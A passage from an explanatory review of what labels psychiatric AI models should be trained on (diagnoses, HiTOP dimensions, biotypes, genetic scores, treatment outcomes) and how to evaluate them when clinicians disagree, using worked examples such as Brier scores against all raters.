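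A dimension can also predict benefit without helping to choose a treatment. Suppose therapy A works better than therapy B for everyone, and its advantage is greatest for anxious patients. An anxiety score then predicts the size of that advantage, but every patient should still get A. The score would affect the choice only if less anxious patients did better with B. Argyriou and colleagues call a dimension that affects the choice "prescriptive", and a model meant to recommend treatments would need prescriptive targets.

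### Models trained on dimensions

Several recent models predict symptom dimensions. Rao, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *WhiSPA*, used research interviews, most lasting 45 to 90 minutes, with 524 psychiatric outpatients. Trained interviewers had rated the patients on all six HiTOP spectra, so the labels did not depend on a questionnaire alone. The researchers adapted Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, so that its internal representation of a spoken passage resembled a text model's representation of the same words. The adapted model outperformed existing speech models on psychological tasks. The study compared ways of processing speech but did not test whether the same patients' diagnoses would have been easier or harder to predict.

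*Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) describes models that were trained on graded symptom scores but tested on a yes-or-no distinction between patients and controls. The researchers trained the models on text that a language model had written to match given scores on the PHQ-9 or on the DASS-21, a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. They then applied the models to transcripts from 115 real people, 63 in a clinical group and 52 in a control group. The PHQ-9 model had an AUC of 0.70 and an accuracy of 62%, while the DASS-21 depression model had an AUC of 0.78 and an accuracy of 68%. Calling everyone clinical would have been right 55% of the time. The models had learned something that carries over to real speech, but separating patients from controls is weak evidence that their scores were accurate.

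*Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared how 16 language models and a group of mental health professionals assessed personality disorders from first-person accounts, both by naming a diagnosis and by rating dimensions. Most of the models scored 57% on the diagnoses, while the professionals averaged 51%. The models recognised 98% of the cases of borderline personality disorder, partly because they diagnosed it too readily, while the professionals recognised 67%. On the dimensional task, recall (the share of correct answers found) was only 45% for the models and 39% for the professionals. The two tasks differ too much to compare their scores directly, but a model that recognises most borderline cases may still be much worse at describing each person's particular problems, and a test with only diagnostic labels would not reveal this.

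A dimensional target needs measured scores, just as a diagnostic target needs diagnoses. In *Evidence-Grounded Mapping of Multimodal Human Sensing to Psychological Transdiagnostic Dimensions*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had seven language models answer 29 questions from a short HiTOP questionnaire on behalf of people in an existing study. The models used data from phones and wearable devices, the participants' answers to other questionnaires, or both. The participants had never filled in the HiTOP questionnaire themselves, so the models' answers could not be compared with theirs. Instead, another language model, GPT 5.4, judged whether each score was reasonable given the evidence, and three clinicians checked a sample of its judgements.

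When the models scored the questions directly, GPT 5.4 accepted 81% of the scores they based on phone and wearable data, but only 8% of those they based on what participants had reported about their own moods and worries. This is odd, because one would expect people's own reports to be the better evidence. When the models first wrote a psychological summary and then scored the questions from the summary alone, the pattern reversed, with GPT 5.4 accepting 22% of the scores based on phone and wearable data and 53% of those based on self-reports. These percentages exclude every question on which a model gave the lowest score because there was no relevant evidence. A model with nine reasonable scores, one unreasonable score and 19 such abstentions would get 90%. Hu and colleagues call their measure "evidence compatibility" and say it is not accuracy.

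None of these studies trained the same model on the same patients twice, once with diagnoses and once with dimensions. So the case for dimensional targets in AI still depends mostly on older evidence that graded scores are better measurements.

### Which dimensions?

A developer who chooses dimensions must also decide which ones. Factor analysis alone does not settle this, because it can only find patterns in the answers to questions that researchers asked. For example, *Textual forma mentis networks bridge language structure, emotional content and psychopathology levels* (2025) predicts three factor scores from interviews with adolescents. One factor combines impaired development, learning difficulties and inattention, and it could not have emerged if the questionnaires had covered only mood.

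Researchers also have to choose how many factors or groups to keep. When Hofman and colleagues sorted their Rotterdam participants by symptoms, three groups scored best on one statistical measure and five on another, so they settled on four. Their clusters of questions were very similar in a second sample of 3,005 people, but that sample answered the same questionnaires.

In *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025) tried to settle such choices with evidence from outside the questionnaires. They took nine questionnaires with 209 questions in total and ran factor analyses on all 511 possible combinations of them. For each combination, they kept one factor, then two, and so on up to five, which gave 15 factors per combination and 7,665 candidate dimensions in all. They tested these candidates on nine datasets with 7,565 people,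 who had done tasks that measured either how well they planned ahead or how confident they were in their own performance.

The researchers compared all these candidates with two dimensions from earlier work. People who scored high on "Anxious-depression" tended to be underconfident, while those who scored high on "Compulsivity and Intrusive Thought" tended to be overconfident and to plan less. Both dimensions were linked to confidence about twice as strongly as the best single questionnaire was. Out of 7,665 candidates, the compulsivity dimension ranked 9th for planning and 23rd for overconfidence. Anxious-depression ranked only 731st for underconfidence, but its scores correlated at 0.95 with those of the top-ranked candidate, so the two were nearly the same dimension. Factors that the researchers built using the cognitive results did hardly any better.

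This is a good reply to the complaint that factor analysis can produce whatever one likes, because the standard analysis, with a broad set of questions, came close to the best of thousands of possible ones. The reply is less complete for overconfidence. The factor that best predicted it correlated at only 0.62 with the compulsivity dimension, yet the two predicted it almost equally well, so noticeably different dimensions can pass the same test. The effects were also small. Even the link between compulsivity and overconfidence explained only about 4% of the differences between people that remained after accounting for age, gender and education. Fox and colleagues compared their factors with questionnaire totals rather than DSM diagnoses, and they acknowledge that a search for dimensions that predict treatment response might favor different ones.

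The general factor, p, had no significant relation to planning in any dataset. It was related to confidence in two datasets, but in opposite directions. Fox and colleagues note that p is almost indistinguishable from the sum of all the answers. A model that detects only general distress might predict p very well, even though it would be poor at detecting depression in a clinic full of anxious people. Some researchers think p reflects how severe and persistent a person's problems are. If they are right, such a model could help a clinic decide whom to see first, but not what to treat them for.

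Dimensions also change as research continues. HiTOP's original structure separated compulsions from psychosis, but Fox and colleagues describe a newer analysis of individual symptoms in which rituals and compulsions belonged to a psychosis factor. A model trained to predict the older spectra would be out of date, just as one trained on DSM-IV diagnoses is. *Modeling psychopathology in high-dimensional vector space* argues more broadly that reducing many symptoms to a few dimensions faces some of the same problems as sorting people into categories. Developers can guard against both problems by storing the answers to individual questions, calculating factor scores from them, and recalculating the scores if the factors change.

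### A factor is not a cause

Symptoms that form a factor may simply cause one another, as network researchers propose. Suppose insomnia causes fatigue and fatigue causes poor concentration, with a correlation of 0.7 at each step. With no other link, insomnia and poor concentration will correlate at 0.49. A single factor that correlates at 0.7 with insomnia, 1 with fatigue and 0.7 with poor concentration reproduces all three correlations exactly. Yet no hidden illness causes the symptoms in this example, and treating the insomnia would relieve all three.

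Conversely, Fox and colleagues point out that people can arrive at the same symptoms by different routes, so two people with identical Distress scores may need different help. A diagnosis that covers two illnesses has the same fault, and using a graded score does not fix it. Van Oosterzee's argument about diagnostic labels therefore applies to dimensions too. A model that predicts Distress scores perfectly has reproduced a construct that researchers built.

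Supporters of symptom dimensions can reply that diagnoses do not reveal causes either, so dimensions can be better targets without revealing them. A dimensional score can be more reliable than a diagnosis and lose less information, even if nobody knows why the symptoms occur together. The links to planning and confidence also suggest that at least some factors weakly reflect something beyond the questionnaires.

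### Decisions still need cut-offs

The committee planning the next DSM wants to keep categories, partly because a doctor must either prescribe a drug or not. McGorry and colleagues accept that clinicians need thresholds, but would set them after measuring the dimension. They would choose a different threshold for each decision, based on factors such as the treatment's side effects and the patient's risk of getting worse. They recommend that researchers try several thresholds on the same sample and compare how many people a clinic would have to treat at each one for one person to benefit.

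Suppose Nadia's clinic offers an online sleep course to anyone with a predicted PHQ-9 score of 5 or more, a therapist appointment at 10, and an urgent assessment at 20. With a predicted score of 9, Nadia would get the course. A model trained on labels cut at 10 might return only "no", and the clinic couldn't use that to decide whether to offer her the course. Hengartner and Lehmann cite ICD-11's treatment of personality disorder as a working example of grades on a continuum. The grades run from no disturbance through "personality difficulties" to mild, moderate and severe disorder.

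Adjustable thresholds work only if the scores are stable, and the scores from Lin's language-model raters were not. A software update that raised Nadia's score from 9 to 14 would send her to a therapist even though her symptoms hadn't changed.

Clinics would still need ICD codes for billing. *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* reports that the HiTOP researchers have made a tool that matches their dimensions to those codes. A clinic could use a dimensional model to plan Nadia's care and still enter F32.9 on the bill. If another developer later collected the clinic's records, the dataset might contain only that code.

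## Would biological measures or clinical outcomes be better targets?

Nadia's diagnosis and symptom scores describe how she feels, but they don't show why she is ill or which treatment would help. A developer could look for the cause in biological measurements, or ignore the cause and train a model on what later happened to patients.

### Starting from functions

The best-known framework of the first kind is RDoC, the Research Domain Criteria of the US National Institute of Mental Health. It starts from basic functions, such as responding to threats and rewards, staying alert, and holding things in working memory, whereas the DSM and HiTOP start from symptoms. Researchers study these functions with behavioural tasks and biological measurements in people with any diagnosis or none. In a study of reward, Nadia might have more in common with a man with schizophrenia who has lost interest in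 everything than with Daniel, who shares her diagnosis but still enjoys things.

Van Oosterzee thinks RDoC could eventually solve the ground truth problem by letting researchers check a model's answer against the underlying biological process. But she adds that the physiology of mental disorders is still so poorly understood that clinical use could be decades away. Szarpak, Rybczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond DSM Categories*, credit RDoC with letting researchers start without a diagnosis, but point out that measuring a function doesn't identify a disease. Several illnesses can impair working memory, so a model that measured it perfectly would still leave a doctor unsure which illness a patient had.

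### Three biotypes of psychosis

Other researchers measure many biological features at once and let an algorithm sort the patients into groups, often called biotypes. The largest effort of this kind in psychosis is the Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network for Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), a North American consortium founded in 2007. *The Brain Architecture of Schizophrenia-Bipolar Psychosis Spectrum*, an essay in Aftab's newsletter, explains its method. The consortium recruited more than 1,900 people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder with psychosis. They took cognitive tests, did eye-movement tasks and listened to sounds while researchers recorded their brain's electrical activity (EEG). The researchers combined 44 measurements into nine scores, and an algorithm used these to group similar patients. Three groups fitted the data best:

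- Biotype 1 has poor cognition and a brain that responds weakly to sounds.
- Biotype 2 has equally poor cognition, but with too much background brain activity and poor control over impulsive responses.
- Biotype 3 is close to normal on most measures.

All three diagnoses occurred in all three biotypes. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a second sample, they found nearly identical groups, and the sorting rules from the two samples put about 89% of people in the same biotype. Chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.83, compared with 0.46 for schizophrenia in the DSM-5 field trials. This comparison favors the biotypes because both rules used the same measurements of each person, whereas the clinicians in the field trials held separate interviews.

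A clustering algorithm will produce groups from almost any data, so better evidence for the biotypes is that they also differ on measures not used to define them, including brain structure and inflammation. *Volume and Tempo* (Greco, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that new EEG features separated the biotypes by 0.9 to 2.2 units, compared with 0.10 to 0.45 for the DSM diagnoses. But those features came from the same two listening tasks that had helped define the biotypes, so the result is weaker support than it appears.

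Biotypes are already used as labels. *Supervised machine learning classification of psychosis biotypes based on brain structure* describes an attempt to recognise them from brain scans. Such a model learns to reproduce the output of a clustering algorithm instead of a psychiatrist's diagnoses. The consortium has also built a cheaper tool that estimates a patient's biotype from 10 or 11 interview ratings, with an AUC of about 0.80, but these ratings mainly separate Biotype 3 from the other two. The distinction between Biotypes 1 and 2 is the one most likely to affect treatment, yet their ratings usually differ by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

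The main treatment idea concerns clozapine, an effective antipsychotic that doctors underuse because of its side effects. It increases the kinds of brain activity that Biotype 1 lacks. Among patients taking it, those with Biotype 1 had roughly normal activity, while those with the other biotypes were further from normal. A clinical trial is now comparing clozapine with risperidone, another antipsychotic, in Biotypes 1 and 2. According to Syfrah's copy of the trial's registry entry, a primary outcome is the change in total score on the PANSS, a scale on which clinicians rate symptoms. The trial therefore still relies on symptom ratings to test whether biologically defined groups are useful.

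The B-SNIP researchers accept that their groups may not be final. In *Differentiating Biomarker Features and Familial Characteristics of B-SNIP Psychosis Biotypes*, they call better treatment outcomes the "ultimate validator" of any such system. The essay reports that the committee planning the next DSM considers the biotypes among the most promising candidate biomarkers, which are the subject of Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues' *The Future of DSM* (2026). The biotypes could still fail, according to the essay, if the three groups turn out to be sections of a single range of severity, or if they are real but useless for choosing a treatment.

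### Two, three, four or six kinds of depression

Brain-based subtypes of depression have been harder to replicate. In 2017 Drysdale and colleagues reported four subtypes, based on how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together while patients rested in a scanner. Patients with different subtypes seemed to respond differently to magnetic stimulation of the brain. But Dinga and colleagues could not reproduce the study's critical statistical result, and Szarpak and colleagues now treat it as a warning that such groups change easily with the method of analysis.

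Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, tried to avoid these problems by using fewer measurements and applying tests that Dinga's group had proposed. They scanned 801 people with depression or anxiety at rest and during tasks, such as looking at sad faces or holding back a response, and derived six biotypes from 41 measures of six brain circuits. The biotypes passed a test against simulated data without clusters, but they were barely separate, with no zone of rarity of the kind Kendell and Jablensky described. Their average silhouette, which compares how close people are to their own group and to the nearest other group, was 0.065, where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

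Some of the participants had also taken part in treatment trials. Among those with an overactive cognitive control circuit who took the antidepressant venlafaxine, 64% responded, a higher rate than in the other biotypes. However, only 50 people across all the biotypes took venlafaxine, and the study compared biotypes on the same drug. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know how different drugs compare for the same biotype. Tozzi and colleagues call for trials that assign treatment by biotype.

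*A Stratified Precision Medicine Trial Targeting Selective Mechanisms of Alpha 2A Agonism* (Williams, Hack and colleagues, 2025) is a small step in that direction. The researchers gave guanfacine, a blood pressure drug that acts on the prefrontal cortex, to people with depression who had poor cognitive control and an underactive control circuit. Of the 17 who completed treatment, 13 improved by at least half on a depression scale. But there was no control group and everyone knew what they were taking, so the study cannot separate the drug's effect from a placebo response or natural recovery. It also didn't test whether guanfacine works equally well for other depressed people.

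The definition of this biotype is not settled either. Williams and colleagues found it in 27% of depressed patients. In Tozzi's study, which shares several authors with theirs, the group with an underactive control circuit included 15 of 801 participants (2%). The definitions differ because Williams's also uses performance on cognitive tests, and a developer who wanted "cognitive biotype" as a label would have to choose between them.

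In the most recent large study, *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on scans from 1,590 patients and 1,308 healthy people to isolate features specific to depression. They found two subtypes, one with more activity than healthy people in several regions and one with less. The higher-activity group responded better to both antidepressants and magnetic stimulation. If one group does better whatever the treatment, the subtype helps with prognosis but not with choosing between the two treatments. The higher-activity group had also been ill for less time, which might explain part of its advantage.

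Zheng and colleagues also found two subtypes in a second large dataset and describe the patterns as consistent, but there were differences. In the first dataset, subtype 1 had more activity than healthy people in the middle occipital and temporal areas, while in the second it had less. Among other recent papers, *Heterogeneity of brain functional connectivity, transcriptome, and neurotransmitter profiles* also reports two subtypes, but based on different measurements, and *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* reports three. These results could all be correct, since the same people can be grouped by height or by blood type, but a label that means something different in each study is a poor target.

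A single "depressed brain" model may also have little to detect. Hamilton, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroimaging correlates of depression established across six large-scale datasets*, analysed 23,417 people and found no link between the severity of depression and resting connectivity that survived statistical correction. They did find smaller volumes or surface areas in several regions, including the frontal cortex. The null result does not rule out subtypes, because a connection that is unusually strong in half of depressed people and unusually weak in the other half would look normal on average.

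### What genes add

Genetic studies give the strongest outside support for looking across diagnoses. A genetic correlation measures how much the same DNA variants are linked to two disorders. *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* reports an average correlation of 0.29 among 11 disorders. The correlation between anxiety and major depression was 0.90, so a model that confuses the two may be picking up a real similarity.

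The shared risk does not appear to be a single general liability. A single factor fitted the 11 disorders rather poorly, with a fit index of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. *Immune markers mediate genetic relationships between immune diseases and psychiatric disorders* found a much better fit (0.97) for 13 disorders with five factors: compulsive, schizophrenia and bipolar, neurodevelopmental, internalizing, and substance use. The two studies covered different disorders, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

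Genetic research still depends on diagnostic labels, because it starts by comparing people who have a diagnosis with people who do not. If doctors often record depression in people who really have an anxiety disorder, the two disorders will look more alike genetically than they are. Polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, also predict individual illness only modestly and work less well for some ancestries than for others. Nadia's score is the same whether she is ill or well, so it cannot show whether she needs help this month.

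### When does a pattern become a disease?

Biotypes, circuit subtypes and genetic factors summarise patterns in data. Szarpak and colleagues propose criteria for judging how much such a pattern proves. They first distinguish three claims: that the pattern describes which features occur together, that it predicts what will happen to patients, and that it has biological validity, meaning that it helps to organise who is liable to the illness, how it appears and how it progresses. A patient's postcode may predict admission to hospital without being part of any illness.

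To count as a candidate "disease axis", a dimension must pass four tests:

- Replication: it recurs in different groups of people, with different instruments and analyses.
- Development: it has recognisable early signs and changes with age or stage of illness in an orderly way.
- Prognosis: it improves predictions of important outcomes beyond what diagnosis and overall severity already provide.
- Specificity: it is more than general distress, long illness, or how ill people had to be before someone referred them.

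The dimension also needs to meet at least one of four criteria: evidence from symptoms, physiology and genes fits together; the dimension narrows down the possible causes; it would change what a clinician does; or its supporters state what would prove them wrong.

None of the constructs that Szarpak and colleagues assess fully passes all four tests. HiTOP's middle-level spectra, such as internalizing, come closest, but support for their specificity is only provisional. RDoC constructs get mixed ratings throughout, polygenic scores replicate well but have only provisional prognostic value, and data-driven biotypes fail the developmental test. Szarpak and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgements, and other experts might disagree. The tests are still useful for AI because a classifier's high accuracy supports only the claim about prediction. The specificity test, for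 example, would catch a "depression" model that detects general distress.

### The case for outcomes

Van Oosterzee recommends that developers predict prognosis, treatment response and events worth preventing. One of her examples is a program that looks for suicide risk in Facebook posts. Suicidal thoughts and attempts are more concrete than a diagnosis, and researchers could check the program's predictions against actual attempts. Her other example is Predictix, which uses genetic information to help choose an antidepressant. Most patients now find a suitable drug by trial and error. A model that shortened the search would help even if "depression" covers several illnesses, because the doctor only has to know which drug will work.

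Outcomes such as the failure of a first drug can guide the choice of the next without any model. epocrates' *After first antipsychotic failure, clozapine may be most effective next step* (2026) summarises a randomised trial that enrolled 654 people with a first episode of psychosis. Among those whose first drug had failed, 62.5% responded to clozapine, 44.7% to amisulpride and 31.7% to olanzapine.

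### Predictions that fail elsewhere

Predicting a response has proved much harder. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018) set out a test using five trials of antipsychotics, with 1,511 patients and 125 measurements per patient. The models had to predict whether a patient's score on the PANSS, a symptom scale, would fall by at least 25% in four weeks. In 2024, Chekroud and colleagues reported in *Science* that such models predicted well within the trial they were trained on but did no better than chance in the others. Training on several trials together did not help.

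Later results are better but modest. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. The models predicted remission after three months with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 63.5–65.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. So prediction across groups is possible, but these models would still misclassify many patients.

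Predictix has also had a mixed result. Its developers' paper, *Optimizing prediction of response to antidepressant medications using machine learning*, tested one of Predictix's three drug models, the one for citalopram, on patients from another study. The model was about as accurate as it had been originally, which the developers found encouraging. But predicting the most common outcome for every patient would have been at least as accurate, because that outcome was unusually common in the new study.

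Like a symptom dimension, a model can predict who will improve without helping to choose a treatment. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2026 review, concludes that most studies did not formally separate predictors of recovery in general from predictors that one drug would work better than another. The best evidence for drug-specific predictors came from a group whose model for escitalopram explained almost nothing about outcomes on nortriptyline, and vice versa.

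The underlying difficulty is that researchers can observe how a patient does only on the treatment that patient received. If Nadia takes escitalopram and recovers, nobody will know how she would have done on nortriptyline. Researchers have to estimate this from similar patients, preferably in trials that assign drugs at random. Those trials usually include far fewer patients than collections of health records do.

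### What an outcome measures

Treatment response may be no more objective than a diagnosis, because researchers usually measure it with the same scales. Chekroud counted a 25% fall in PANSS score as a response, while Williams required a 50% fall on a depression scale. If a patient plays down her symptoms before treatment, her score has less room to improve. The cut-off, the scale and the date of the second rating all affect the label.

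Suicide attempts are clearer events, but they are rare. Suppose 50 of a service's 10,000 patients attempt suicide in a year, and a model identifies 40 of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the other 9,950. It will flag 1,035 people, of whom about 4% will make an attempt. Relapse is more common, but a developer may have to wait years to observe it, and by then the clinic may have changed its treatments.

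Treatment also changes the outcomes a model learns from. Suppose a clinic closely watches 100 patients who have suicide plans, and five of them attempt suicide. Another 100 patients have no plans and receive no extra care, and eight of them attempt suicide. A model trained on these records, without information about the extra care, would learn that patients with plans are at lower risk. If staff then withdrew the extra care, they would remove what had kept attempts low among those patients.

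Hospital admission is common and easy to find in records, but it depends on whether a bed is available. Suppose two towns each have 200 psychiatric outpatients who will have a crisis that calls for admission. Northtown's hospital has room for 160 of its 200, and Southtown's has room for 60. A model that can detect an approaching crisis and has patients' addresses will learn to predict an 80% chance of admission for a patient in crisis in Northtown and 30% in Southtown. If a patient moved from Northtown to Southtown during a crisis, their predicted risk would fall by 50 percentage points even though they were just as ill.

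With a cut-off of 50%, the model would flag only the 200 patients in Northtown. Its accuracy would be 95%, compared with 91% for a model that flagged all 400 people in crisis. A developer who compared accuracy would again choose the model that misses half the people in need. A manager who used that model to decide where to send crisis teams would favour the town that already had more beds. Recording every request for admission would help, but doctors in Southtown may have stopped making requests.

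### Choosing a target for a decision

The targets are useful for different decisions:

| Target | What researchers check it against | Known weakness | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Another clinician's or interviewer's judgement | Raters disagree, and one category may cover several illnesses | Access to care, billing, a first treatment |
| Symptom dimension | Repeated ratings, later impairment | Leaves out the cause | How much help to offer, whether a patient is improving |
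| RDoC measure | Behavioural tasks and biological recordings | Does not identify an illness | Which mechanism to study |
| Psychosis biotype | A second sample, measures not used to form the groups | No proven benefit for treatment yet | Whom to recruit for a trial |
| Circuit subtype of depression | New scans, treatment results | Studies disagree on the number and nature of subtypes | Whom to recruit for a trial |
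| Polygenic score | Diagnoses in other samples | Predicts modestly, transfers poorly between ancestries | Research on risk and prevention |
| Treatment response | Symptom scales before and after treatment | May reflect recovery on any treatment | Which treatment to try, if randomised comparisons support it |
| Relapse or admission | Later records | Slow to appear, depends on care and available beds | How closely to follow a patient, how many beds to plan for |
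| Suicide attempt | Later events | Rare, and preventive care changes the figures | Whom to assess more fully |

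## How should a model be tested when experts disagree on the right answer?

After a developer chooses a target, testers have to check how well the model predicts it. Most psychiatric targets have no set of correct answers that every expert accepts. Testers can still learn a lot if they measure the disagreement and include it in the results.

### Planning the test

A company that wants to sell a depression model to Nadia's diabetes clinic should start by writing down exactly what the model predicts. "Detects depression" is too vague. "Predicts whether a clinician using the SCID would diagnose current major depression" is specific enough to test, and so is "predicts whether depressive symptoms will keep the patient from working in six months". A model could do well on one of these and badly on the other.

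For the SCID target, at least two clinicians should interview each test patient separately, without knowing each other's diagnosis or the model's output. Having both rate one recording would be cheaper, but it would not show whether the patient's answers change between interviews.

The company should then publish the clinicians' agreement with each other beside the model's agreement with each of them. A kappa of 0.45 between model and clinician is close to the clinicians' own agreement if they reach only 0.50 with each other, but far below it if they reach 0.80. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) treats such agreement figures as necessary for interpreting any claim about performance. In the field trials, clinicians agreed so little about depression that even a perfect model would have matched only about 80% of the labels.

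The model should be tested on the patients the clinic actually sees, for example the next 400 who attend. Some will have panic attacks, a drinking problem or unexplained exhaustion. Excluding them would make the model look more accurate than it is in practice, as with the hypothetical model whose flags were right 89% of the time in a study of selected patients and 47% of the time in a clinic. If the two clinicians can't agree on a patient's diagnosis, that patient should stay in the test with both diagnoses recorded.

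The company also needs to compare the model's scores and the clinicians' agreement across patient groups. Equal scores don't prove fairness if the clinicians overlook the same people as the model. As a partial check, other clinicians could diagnose from transcripts with all signs of the patient's race and sex removed. If their diagnoses differ from the face-to-face ones mainly in one group, the labels for that group are suspect.

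Next, the company should score the same predictions against several labels, such as the SCID, the PHQ-9 and the clinic's diagnosis codes. If the AUC were 0.88 against the codes and 0.70 against the SCID, the model would probably have learned whom the clinic's doctors tend to diagnose. Random errors in the codes couldn't explain that gap, since they would lower the score against the codes.

Finally, researchers should find out what happened a year later to every patient on whom the model and the clinicians disagreed, and to a random sample of the rest. If they also record treatment, this could show whether the model detected something the clinicians missed.

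### What a consensus panel hides

Many studies avoid the problem by giving each patient one agreed label. The experts vote, talk until they agree, or send disputed cases to a senior colleague. Pathologists do this too. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), a panel reached a majority diagnosis in 720 of 792 cases, but all its members agreed in only 424. In a dataset of majority labels, the other 296 diagnoses would look as certain as the 424 unanimous ones. The panel was unanimous about only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas, the early cases where a second opinion might matter most.

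Discussion between experts can correct a simple slip, such as a misread date. But a senior colleague who breaks a tie is not necessarily right. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a different adjudicator might have decided the other way, so they count the adjudicator's answer as one more opinion.

They also use a simple coin-toss model to show how majority labels affect scores. If 90% of experts choose the majority answer in each case, another expert from the same group will match it about 90% of the time, while someone flipping a coin will match it 50% of the time. If only 60% choose the majority answer, the expert's expected score falls to 60% and the coin-flipper's stays at 50%. On 100 such cases, the expert has almost no chance of scoring 80%. A test full of disputed cases can therefore barely distinguish an expert from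 a guesser, and a weak AI model may score about as well as a doctor.

Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern in 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where all five had agreed and 63% where they had split three to two. Agreement among the five also affected how the models appeared to compare with the radiologists. The comparison used F1, a score out of 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of positive findings that are correct. At spotting medical devices in the X-rays, the radiologists' F1 fell from 0.98 on the unanimous cases to 0.72 on the split ones. The models scored about 0.76 on the split cases and so appeared to beat the radiologists, but two leading models trailed them by more than 0.20 on the unanimous cases.

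Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. In psychiatry, this would show how a model does on clear cases without removing people like Nadia from the test.

### Six say depression, four say bipolar disorder

Testers can also score a model against the whole spread of expert opinion. Suppose ten clinicians assess a man with severe low mood, and six diagnose major depression while four diagnose bipolar disorder. A model that gives depression a probability of 60% and bipolar disorder 40% matches this spread.

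The majority label is "depression", so a model that gives depression a 60% probability and a model that gives it 100% both count as correct. Testers can compare them with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the predicted probability and the label, so 0 is perfect. Against the majority label, the first model scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and the second scores 0. Scoring against the majority label therefore rewards certainty, even though four of the ten clinicians disagreed with that label.

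We now score each model against all ten clinicians and take the average. For the 60/40 model, the six who chose depression each contribute 0.16 and the four who chose bipolar disorder each contribute 0.36, so the average is 0.24. For the certain model, the six each contribute 0 and the four each contribute 1, so the average is 0.40.

| Probability of depression / bipolar disorder | Correct by majority label? | Brier score, majority label | Brier score, all ten clinicians |
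|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | yes | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 90% / 10% | yes | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 60% / 40% | yes | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 40% / 60% | no | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0% / 100% | no | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The 60/40 answer is now the best possible. The 40/60 answer is wrong by majority label, but it is closer to the clinicians' opinions than an answer of 100% depression. No model can score below 0.24 on this patient, so 0.24 is the fair benchmark for him.

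*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AUC in a similar way. The man would count as 0.6 of a depression case and 0.4 of a non-case. Suppose all ten clinicians diagnose a woman with depression. Under majority labels, she and the man are both "depressed", so the model's AUC is the same whichever of them it ranks higher. Under the adapted AUC, the model scores better if it ranks the woman higher.

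When Lionetti and colleagues applied such scores to medical images, the ranking of models often changed, and sometimes a different model came first. The rankings were also more stable when they resampled the experts' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that choosing models this way helps patients. They urge others to release every expert's rating, because a majority label doesn't show how the experts split.

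But the 60/40 split describes the clinicians' opinions, and the patient's diagnosis may be much clearer. Any past manic or hypomanic episode would rule out major depression. Perhaps four clinicians asked about a week five years ago when he hardly slept and spent his savings, and the other six didn't. In that case, the four are right, and a model that was certain of bipolar disorder would also be right but get the worst score in the last column. Scoring against the spread makes sense when the evidence is ambiguous, but it penalises a model for using evidence that most clinicians missed. Interviewing the man's sister or following him for a year might show which situation this is.

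### Estimating who is wrong

Another approach is to estimate how often each clinician makes each kind of mistake. Rater-error models treat the true diagnosis as unknown and estimate the diagnoses and error rates that together best explain the clinicians' answers. They then give more weight to the more dependable answers.

Suppose clinicians recognise bipolar disorder in only half of the people who have it, and wrongly diagnose it in 5% of people with depression. On average, about five of the ten clinicians would then diagnose bipolar disorder if the man had it, and fewer than one would if he had depression. Four did, which is about 213 times as likely if he has bipolar disorder as if he has depression. Even if only 20% of similar patients have bipolar disorder, the probability that he has it is 98%, so the majority label of depression is almost certainly wrong.

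Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) evaluated models that classify skin conditions in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. They used dermatologists' answers to estimate many plausible sets of probabilities for the possible conditions in each case, then scored the models against each set and averaged the results. They found that conventional scoring had overestimated the models' performance.

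The 98% figure depends on the clinicians' errors being independent, and they often aren't. In two of Boberg's schizophrenia cases, for example, the doctors' most common diagnosis was wrong. A program given only their answers could easily treat that diagnosis as correct and rate the doctors who had followed the ICD-10 rules as less accurate. Researchers can guard against this by measuring error rates on patients whose diagnosis later became clear.

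### Letting the model decline

A model may also abstain, declining to answer and passing the patient to a clinician. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) describes models trained to predict which patients doctors would disagree about. The models' scores also helped predict when the doctors' combined grade would differ from the grade reached by adjudication. For the man with low mood, a message such as "depression or bipolar disorder, ask about past mania" would be more useful than a forced choice.

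*MS-DKC* (2026), a framework for medical imaging datasets, suggests testing abstention with a risk-coverage analysis, which compares a model's error rate with the share of patients it answers for. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of 100 patients. If it declines to answer for the 30 patients where its confidence is lowest, and 12 of its errors are among them, it makes 8 errors in 70 answers. Its error rate falls from 20% to 11%.

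The clinic benefits only if someone competent sees the other 30. The developer should also report what kinds of patients they are, because a model that declined mostly for patients with two disorders, or for one ethnic group, would help least with the patients for whom clinicians may need it most. Abstention also doesn't protect against systematic error. A model that had learned the diabetes clinic's habits might classify Nadia as well with high confidence, and so would never refer her.

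### What the reporting rules require

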